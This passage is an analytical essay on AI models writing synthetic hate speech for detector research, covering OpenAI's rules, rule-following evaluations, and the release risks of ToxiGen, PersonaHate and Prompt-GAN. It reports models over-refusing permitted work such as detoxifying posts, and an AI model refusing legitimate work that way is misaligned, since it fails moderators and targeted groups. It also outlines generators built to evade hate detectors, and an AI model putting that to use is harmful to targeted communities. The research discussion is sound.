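A separate root rule covers requests to translate, paraphrase, summarise or classify text the user has provided. OpenAI tells its models to do this even when the result would ordinarily be disallowed, because someone who already has the text gains little from a new version. OpenAI lists content moderation and annotation among the legitimate reasons for such requests. The model may not add disallowed material, and OpenAI explicitly rejects a "good cause" exception for research.

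This exception may not cover hateful text. OpenAI limits it to "restricted or sensitive content" and adds that it overrides no other policy. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists dangerous information and personal data as restricted content, and erotica and gore as sensitive content. Hateful content has its own rule outside both categories. Read literally, the exception wouldn't permit a model to paraphrase one antisemitic post into another. However, the mention of moderation suggests that it would, because moderators and annotators routinely work with hateful text. OpenAI could resolve the ambiguity by adding another example.

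Detoxification is easier to judge. The rule on hateful content restricts what the model writes, and a polite version of a hateful post isn't hateful. GPT-4o-mini refused or lectured in response to 11.78% of the HateXplain posts, which is almost certainly not what OpenAI wants.

#### How closely models follow their rules

Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. Ahmed and colleagues used one language model to write 20 test questions for each rule and others to judge the answers. When each company's own model did the judging, Anthropic's model followed its company's rules in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. The researchers deliberately included hard questions, so ordinary users would probably see fewer violations.

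Some of the violations were also recorded only because the judges read the rules too literally. OpenAI wanted its models to give only generic advice in emergencies, so the judges marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save a life. A judge that read the rule on hateful content just as literally might count any quoted slogan as a violation, even if the explanation around it was critical.

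OpenAI has since tested newer models itself. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that GPT-4o followed the rules in 72% of 596 test conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The conversations represent everyday use and cover 225 points in the rules, with an average of fewer than three conversations per point. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The results suggest that newer models follow the rules more closely, but the overall scores don't show how often a model wrongly writes hateful text or wrongly refuses to discuss it.

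### One request for coded examples

Suppose a researcher is training a detector to recognise the antisemitic sense of "cosmopolitan" and asks one of OpenAI's models for help. She could ask for several kinds of text, which the October 2025 rules treat differently.

| Request | Likely answer under the rules |
|---|---|
| Explain what the word means to some antisemites | Yes |
| Quote one documented antisemitic use and explain the harm | Yes, with the source and the explanation |
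| Label 500 posts that she supplies | Yes |
| Write 500 posts that use the word in its ordinary sense | Yes |
| Write 500 posts that criticise the antisemitic sense | Yes |
| Paraphrase 500 antisemitic posts that she supplies | Unclear |
| Write 500 new antisemitic posts | Probably no |

The last request matters most for synthetic data. The researcher could argue that her posts depict hate in an analytical context, which the rule allows, and that labelling each one "hateful" makes the context plain. The propaganda example counts against her, because OpenAI requires an explanation that criticises the quoted line and treats a neutral note about the line's origin as too little. A one-word label provides even less, and 500 finished posts with a label each look more like the disowned pamphlet than the annotated leaflet.

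A model could satisfy the requirement for context by attaching a critical explanation to every post. The researcher would then have to remove the explanations before training, or the detector would learn to recognise them. Removing them would leave the bare posts that the requirement was meant to prevent, so it works for human readers but is poorly suited to training data.

Telling the model about the detector would probably change little, because nobody can override a root rule by stating a purpose. Under the rules as written, even OpenAI could not exempt approved researchers by sending the model a special message. It would have to change the rule or give them a differently trained model. The rule depends on how the text presents the hate, not on whether anyone asserts it, so a labelled example is not exempt just because it only mentions hateful language.

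Under the rules, the model can still write two of the three parts of her training set, the ordinary uses of the word and the criticism of the code. For the antisemitic uses, she can turn to the real passages in Silent Signals, though she would have no synthetic examples to add variety. The loss would be greater for an obscure code with only a handful of recorded uses.

### Refusing, complying or asking for context

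OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced the first draft of the company's rules for its models, describes the underlying conflict. In its example, a security company wants synthetic phishing emails to train classifiers that protect its customers, but the same ability would be harmful if scammers used it. The announcement uses this example to show that good intentions can conflict in practice, and it doesn't say whether the model should write the emails.

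Hate speech fits this pattern closely. The researcher and a person who wants to harass Jews would receive the same 500 posts, and the model can't check which of them is asking. A phishing email has to deceive someone to work, but a hateful post can demean its readers without deceiving anyone. A coded post does both, conveying contempt to some readers and hiding it from the rest, including moderators.

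#### Whether availability elsewhere matters

Critics of refusal can argue that it prevents very little, because a harasser refused by one commercial model can download a different model the same day. Llama 3.1, for example, gave usable answers to 99.2% of PersonaHate's requests and runs on hardware that a hobbyist could rent.

The availability of open models also weakens the case for complying, because researchers can use them just as harassers can. Zhang and colleagues obtained 94.5% of their hateful texts from open models, and refusals by commercial models hardly affected the size of the collection. A developer's choice therefore matters less than it seems to, but the availability of open models doesn't show whether to comply or refuse.

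This changes if commercial models can do something that open ones can't. A larger, more recent model may have been trained on codes that a small one wasn't, and may write them more convincingly. Its examples would then be more useful for both training detectors and harassing people. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk would depend on how much detectors improve, and researchers have so far measured modest gains on coded hate.

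#### The cost of refusing too much

A model trained to avoid hateful text also tends to avoid text that merely looks hateful. The models that Im and colleagues tested refused to clean up hateful posts, and in PersonaHate, Claude and Gemini rejected most requests for a favourable opinion. Because moderators, teachers and members of the targeted group have more reason to discuss the subject than harassers do, they would run into these refusals more often.

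These failures are an argument for more accurate refusals, but they don't show that models should agree to compose hate speech. A model could in principle write praise, rewrite insults and classify posts without fail while still declining to compose 500 antisemitic messages. Models almost always answer when asked to classify hate, which suggests that this separation is achievable.

#### What a stated purpose is worth

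Asking the researcher to explain her purpose doesn't reliably screen out harassers, who can give the same explanation. In its rule on illegal activities, OpenAI tells its models never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. They should assume good faith and help, unless another rule forbids it or the user has revealed a bad purpose. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb as a geometry problem but must refuse if the user says he wants to build the bomb.

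A model can reasonably give more weight to an admission of bad intent than to a claim of good intent, because the admission works against the person making it and the claim is easy to make. OpenAI hasn't always dismissed claims of good intent, though. In the 2024 announcement, it recommended refusing a user who wanted tips for getting away with shoplifting but answering a shop owner who asked which methods to look out for. OpenAI accepted that a thief might pose as a shop owner, and treated this as misuse by the person rather than a fault of the model.

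Giving a shop owner a list of shoplifting methods is more like giving a moderator a glossary of dog whistles than like writing 500 hateful posts. The shop owner needs to understand what thieves do and the moderator needs to understand what the codes mean, so an explanation is enough for both. Their stated purposes make explaining more appropriate, but an explanation is still different from a large supply of finished hateful posts.

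Questions can still be useful if they help the model do the work better. It could ask which code the detector must recognise, whether the researcher already has real examples, and whether her detector's main problem is missed hate or false alarms. If the problem is false alarms, she needs harmless and critical uses of the coded word, which the model can write without reservation. A harasser would gain nothing by lying in response, because the answers change what kind of help the model gives, not whether it will write hate.

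#### Who should make the exception

One could also let the model weigh the benefit of better detectors against the harm of new hateful text, case by case. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* rejects this approach in general, arguing that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it "would be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is an argument for obeying users by default and keeping exceptions few and explicit. For coded hate speech, it supports a predictable rule over a model's own judgement of whether a research project is worthwhile.

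OpenAI trained its moderation model partly on synthetic sentences that insult named groups, which shows that it doesn't consider synthetic hateful text wrong in itself. The company knew who was making those sentences, what they were for and where they would be stored, while a model in a conversation has none of this information. That difference justifies treating the two cases differently, but it also puts outside researchers at a disadvantage regardless of the quality of their work.

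Partial help seems to be the most defensible answer to the request about "cosmopolitan". The model would explain the code, show one or two documented uses with a critical explanation, label the researcher's posts, and write the ordinary and critical uses that her training set needs. It would openly decline to write the 500 new antisemitic posts and suggest a collection of real ones instead. A developer that wanted to support this research more fully could verify applicants and give them separate access, as it would for other work that can be useful or harmful depending on who does it. The decision would then be made by people who can check a university address and ask what will happen to the data.

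## The risks of making and releasing the examples

A model's refusal to write 500 antisemitic posts does little to prevent harm if anyone can download a file of similar posts. Researchers who build training sets therefore face the same risk of misuse as model developers, but on a larger scale, because they produce tens of thousands of hateful sentences and usually want other people to use them.

### How each output could cause harm

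Finished sentences take the least skill to misuse, because a harasser only has to copy them. They would probably hurt readers as much as abuse written by people does. When Hartvigsen and colleagues asked annotators how harmful each ToxiGen sentence would be if a person had written it and if an AI system had, the ratings hardly differed. Large collections also suit coordinated harassment, which needs many messages that don't look alike. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, includes malicious campaigns among the social risks of language models.

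A code word could do more lasting damage than a sentence. Moderators can delete a sentence, but a community that adopts a new code word will write its own sentences with it. Researchers who choose words because detectors miss them do part of that community's testing for it. Adoption is the difficult step, though, because readers can't understand a code they have never seen. Nobody appears to have published a set of coined hate codes. The closest existing case is ALICE, which picked words to mislead one detector. Hartvigsen and colleagues report that its output got past five publicly available systems.

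Generators are the most dangerous of the three. A platform can block exact copies of published sentences, but a generator writes new ones about any group or event. Govers worries about governments automating this work and cites US intelligence findings on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that paid people to post divisive material. Because Prompt-GAN does not alter its language model, its sensitive part is a set of short instructions, which are much easier to copy and pass on than a retrained model.

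### How much a published collection adds

Extremists already write a great deal, and much of it is easy to obtain. The archive of 4chan posts behind PersonaHate was public before the project began. From three and a half years of posts on that one board, Zhang and colleagues took 305,616 long ones with high scores for attacks on identity, nearly three times the number of hateful texts in PersonaHate. They also point out that the generators they used were already available, so their project didn't create the ability to produce hate.

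Hartvigsen and colleagues argue that ignoring possible misuse "does not make it go away", and that publication helps people defend the targeted groups. Govers compares his work to ethical hacking, in which researchers attack a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses before criminals do. But a software company can often repair a flaw before the researcher publishes it. Because nobody can repair every hate detector at once, and training on synthetic examples has so far brought modest gains on implicit hate, a sentence that misleads detectors today may keep doing so long after publication.

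The size of a collection is also a poor measure of what it adds. The 4chan archive contains long, rambling posts, many of which existing software already recognises as abusive. ToxiGen contains short sentences, nearly all free of profanity and sorted by target. It also gives a detector's score for each sentence, which helps researchers find difficult examples but could also help a harasser. Zhang and colleagues concede that combining available parts into a working system may add to the risk of misuse.

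The claim that such material exists anyway is weakest for groups that extremists seldom write about. PersonaHate has 4,332 hateful texts about Pacific Islanders, 3,282 about Black people and 2,995 about people with impaired hearing. These numbers reflect how the researchers designed the collection, not how often people attack each group. Several thousand insults aimed at a rarely attacked group may add a lot to what is already online, even though one more aimed at a frequent target adds little.

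The case for open release is fairly strong for ordinary examples of familiar prejudice, weaker for sentences selected to evade detectors, and weaker still for a working generator. The papers from all three projects discuss misuse, but they were published too early to show whether any followed.

### What the projects released and withheld

| Project | Published | Restricted | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
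| ToxiGen | All sentences, 26,000 prompts, code and trained detectors | The paper sets no access terms | Crowd workers, after a strong warning and signed consent |
| PersonaHate | Code, 2,285 profiles and part of the training set | Most of the generated texts; use terms for the rest | Three annotators per checked text; the paper describes no safeguards for them |
| Prompt-GAN | A thesis describing the method | Access for academics only, on request and after review | Synthetic data is meant to reduce the need for annotators |

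ToxiGen's openness benefits science because other researchers can inspect and correct its noisy labels. To help with this, Hartvigsen and colleagues published a second set of labels from a detector trained on human ratings. They also put a content warning on the paper, which prepares readers for the material but does not prevent misuse.

Zhang and colleagues were more cautious. They promise "responsible-use terms", no unrestricted interface for generating hate, and prompts with sensitive parts removed "where necessary". They don't explain when that would be necessary, and the code they list for release includes the part that constructs prompts. Generating all the texts cost only about $120 in fees, plus computing time and the separate cost of labelling, so withholding most of them is a weak barrier to anyone who can run the code. Withholding them may hinder researchers more, because running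 the code again would produce different texts from the ones behind the published results. Terms of use are also a weak barrier, since they restrain only people who intend to follow them, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention checking who downloads the material.

Govers's arrangement is the strictest because a person reviews each request. Someone could still rebuild the system from the thesis, but that takes more skill than downloading it. The arrangement also depends on somebody continuing to answer requests years later.

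Researchers could combine these approaches by publishing the harmless half of a collection openly and reviewing requests for the hateful half, with the strictest checks for sentences that detectors miss. Releasing trained detectors spares most users from handling the sentences. This still carries some risk, because people can use a public detector to check whether it would flag a hateful post before they send it.

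#### Care for annotators

Hartvigsen and colleagues recruited people who had already annotated toxic language, and 51 took part. If the same 51 people rated both of ToxiGen's samples, they read an average of more than 220 sentences each. The paper reports no limit on one person's share and no support afterwards. Signed consent is valuable, but people can't know from a warning at the start how they will feel after 200 sentences. The work may also do harm beyond distress, since the paper cites research linking exposure to hate speech with greater prejudice.

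PersonaHate used six automatic judges for most of this reading, but three annotators each assessed 400 items in each of three evaluations, or 3,600 assessments in all. One evaluation required them to read original 4chan posts. The ethics section mentions only limited inspection by the researchers, so the annotators may have been the researchers.

Govers adds that people who collect real extremist posts risk retaliation from those who wrote them. Synthetic text largely removes that risk, but someone still has to read it for the labels to be reliable. At 30 seconds per text, one expert would need about 730 hours to search PersonaHate's 87,602 disputed texts for missed codes. Reading more texts would find more missed codes but expose annotators to more hate speech, so it would be reasonable to have experts read a sample in short sessions.

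### Privacy

Researchers who store real posts may keep them after the writer has deleted them. Govers argues that even people who post publicly would object to a permanent record that labels them extremists. A synthetic post has no author who could make that objection.

This advantage is only partial, because all three projects started with real posts. ToxiGen's published prompts include sentences taken from Reddit and hate forums. Prompt-GAN draws its vocabulary from real posts and requires them to evaluate its output. Generators can also produce a real person's name by chance. Govers searched for the user names that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo had produced and found matches only for public figures and organisations, but he warns that private people could be affected. A chance match might be worse than a copied post, because it would attribute hate to someone who never wrote it.

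#### PersonaHate's profiles

Zhang and colleagues state that their method "does not collect private user data". This is true in the narrow sense that the posts were public, their writers used an anonymous forum, and no post went into the training set. But each profile GPT-4o inferred from a post is new information about a real person. The paper also prints several posts in full, with their 4chan numbers and the inferred profiles. One profile mentions the writer's professional training and thoughts of emigrating, details that an acquaintance might recognise.

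Annotators rated how faithfully the profiles reflected the posts, giving an average of 4.2 out of 5. The researchers present this as a sign of quality, but it is a drawback for privacy because an accurate profile reveals more than an inaccurate one. The sampling method adds to the risk by favouring unusual profiles, which are more likely to point to one person. The 1,285 profiles from 4chan are therefore probably more identifying than a random selection would be.

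The risk to any one writer is still small. Apart from the printed examples, the records don't appear to include post numbers, and a 4chan post number doesn't reveal the writer's name. Unfair labels may be the more common problem. The paper calls all of these profiles "hateful personas", including the one based on a complaint about a television series. The researchers could have removed jobs, places and plans from the profiles before release. They could also have relied on the general profiles from PersonaHub, though these would have produced fewer hateful texts.

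PersonaHate avoids republishing most real posts, but it still uses real people's data. A project would have to invent its speakers to claim that it uses no real people's data.

### Lost data and neglected groups

Collections of real posts can shrink after publication. Some Twitter collections contain only tweet ID numbers, which researchers use to retrieve the text from Twitter. Govers reports that new rules in 2021 stopped researchers from retrieving tweets by suspended accounts. This affected a collection by Waseem and Hovy that ten of the 51 studies in his review had used. Such losses probably remove hateful tweets more often than harmless ones, because platforms suspend accounts for hate, so the remaining data is distorted as well as smaller.

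The Davidson collection survived because its creators had stored the text of the tweets. Storing real posts permanently reduces privacy, because their writers may want them deleted. Synthetic text avoids this conflict, but its code words still become obsolete, which limits its use for training a detector.

Synthetic data can also cover groups that are rare in real collections. In HateXplain, the three most common target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled posts and the ten least common for 2.7%. PersonaHate's training set covers its 34 groups almost equally. Existing detectors need improvement on some groups. On HateBenchSet, Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 92.8% for hate against Christians but 63.5% for hate against heterosexual people.

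The projects differ in which groups they include. Hartvigsen and colleagues left out white, heterosexual and able-bodied people because they wanted to shift power towards groups with a history of oppression. Zhang and colleagues included white and heterosexual people, which suits a platform whose rules protect everyone equally. Both collections are in English, and PersonaHate doesn't cover people who belong to several targeted groups. Balancing the number of examples per group also doesn't guarantee that they're realistic. If real hate against a group is scarce, researchers have little to compare the generated sentences with, and those sentences may contain stereotypes that nobody uses.

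### When the text becomes training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, so a published collection of examples could end up in the training data of later models. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, August 2026) estimated how much extremist text is already in Dolma, an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. Most of Dolma comes from widely used web collections, so many other models have probably learned from the same documents.

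The researchers randomly sampled 200,000 documents and had language models flag those that met any of three definitions of extremism. Gemma 4, the most cautious model, flagged 390, and GPT-4o mini confirmed 217 of them. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, closely read 30 of the confirmed documents and classed ten as extremist and six as other hate speech. The other 14 included news reports about terrorism, as well as political texts that were impossible to judge without more context.

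If about half of the 217 documents were extremist or hateful, the sample contained roughly 100 such documents, or one in 2,000. At that rate, Dolma's approximately 5 billion documents other than computer code would include 2.5 million. Nikolaev and Mattheis allow for a tenfold overestimate and conclude that there are at least hundreds of thousands. The estimate of one half is based on only thirty documents, and the true share could plausibly be between 36% and 70%, but the tenfold allowance covers that range. The count could also be too low, because nobody checked the documents that the models rejected.

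Nikolaev and Mattheis didn't test whether people or machines had written the documents, so it is unknown whether any of them were synthetic. ToxiGen came out two years before the 2024 paper that introduced Dolma and could in principle be in it. Its 274,186 sentences average about 90 characters, so they come to perhaps 6 million tokens, or two of every million tokens in a corpus of Dolma's size. So little text is unlikely to change a model's general behaviour. However, Nikolaev and Mattheis warn that models can memorise even small amounts of extremist text and repeat it word for word.

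Extremist or hateful text can end up in a corpus even if it was published with good intentions. One source of such documents in the corpus was an archive of leaked chats, which investigators had published to expose extremist groups. The corpus included the chats but not the reason they were published. A synthetic collection could lose its context in the same way if a program copied the sentences without the column of labels.

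#### Removing it or keeping it with context

Nikolaev and Mattheis leave open whether developers should remove extremist text or keep it with an explanation. Removal reduces the chance that a model will repeat the text or make its ideas seem normal by presenting them without comment. They also cite evidence that later safety training is unreliable, which is a reason to deal with the problem earlier. But they also note that models have difficulty identifying fringe political positions when they have seen few examples. A model never trained on the antisemitic sense of "cosmopolitan" could not detect it or explain it to a moderator.

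Removing unexplained hate while keeping glossaries, reporting and criticism seems a sensible compromise, but it is hard to do for coded hate because the filter would have to recognise the codes, which detectors already struggle to do. Blocking whole websites doesn't solve this either, because most of the clearly extremist sites supplied only one document each to the sample, although the forum Kiwi Farms supplied five. The 30 documents that Mattheis read contained no jihadist propaganda. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that strict rules against banned organisations may have kept it off the web, but those rules rely on official lists of groups, and there is no official list of dog whistles.

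Synthetic collections should be easier to handle than scattered forum posts because their creators know which texts they contain. The creators could add a distinctive marker to every record so that developers could search for the collection and exclude it. They could also publish each sentence with its label and a short explanation, and supply a program that removes these additions before a detector is trained. These measures would not stop a harasser, but they would make a later model less likely to learn the sentences as ordinary text.
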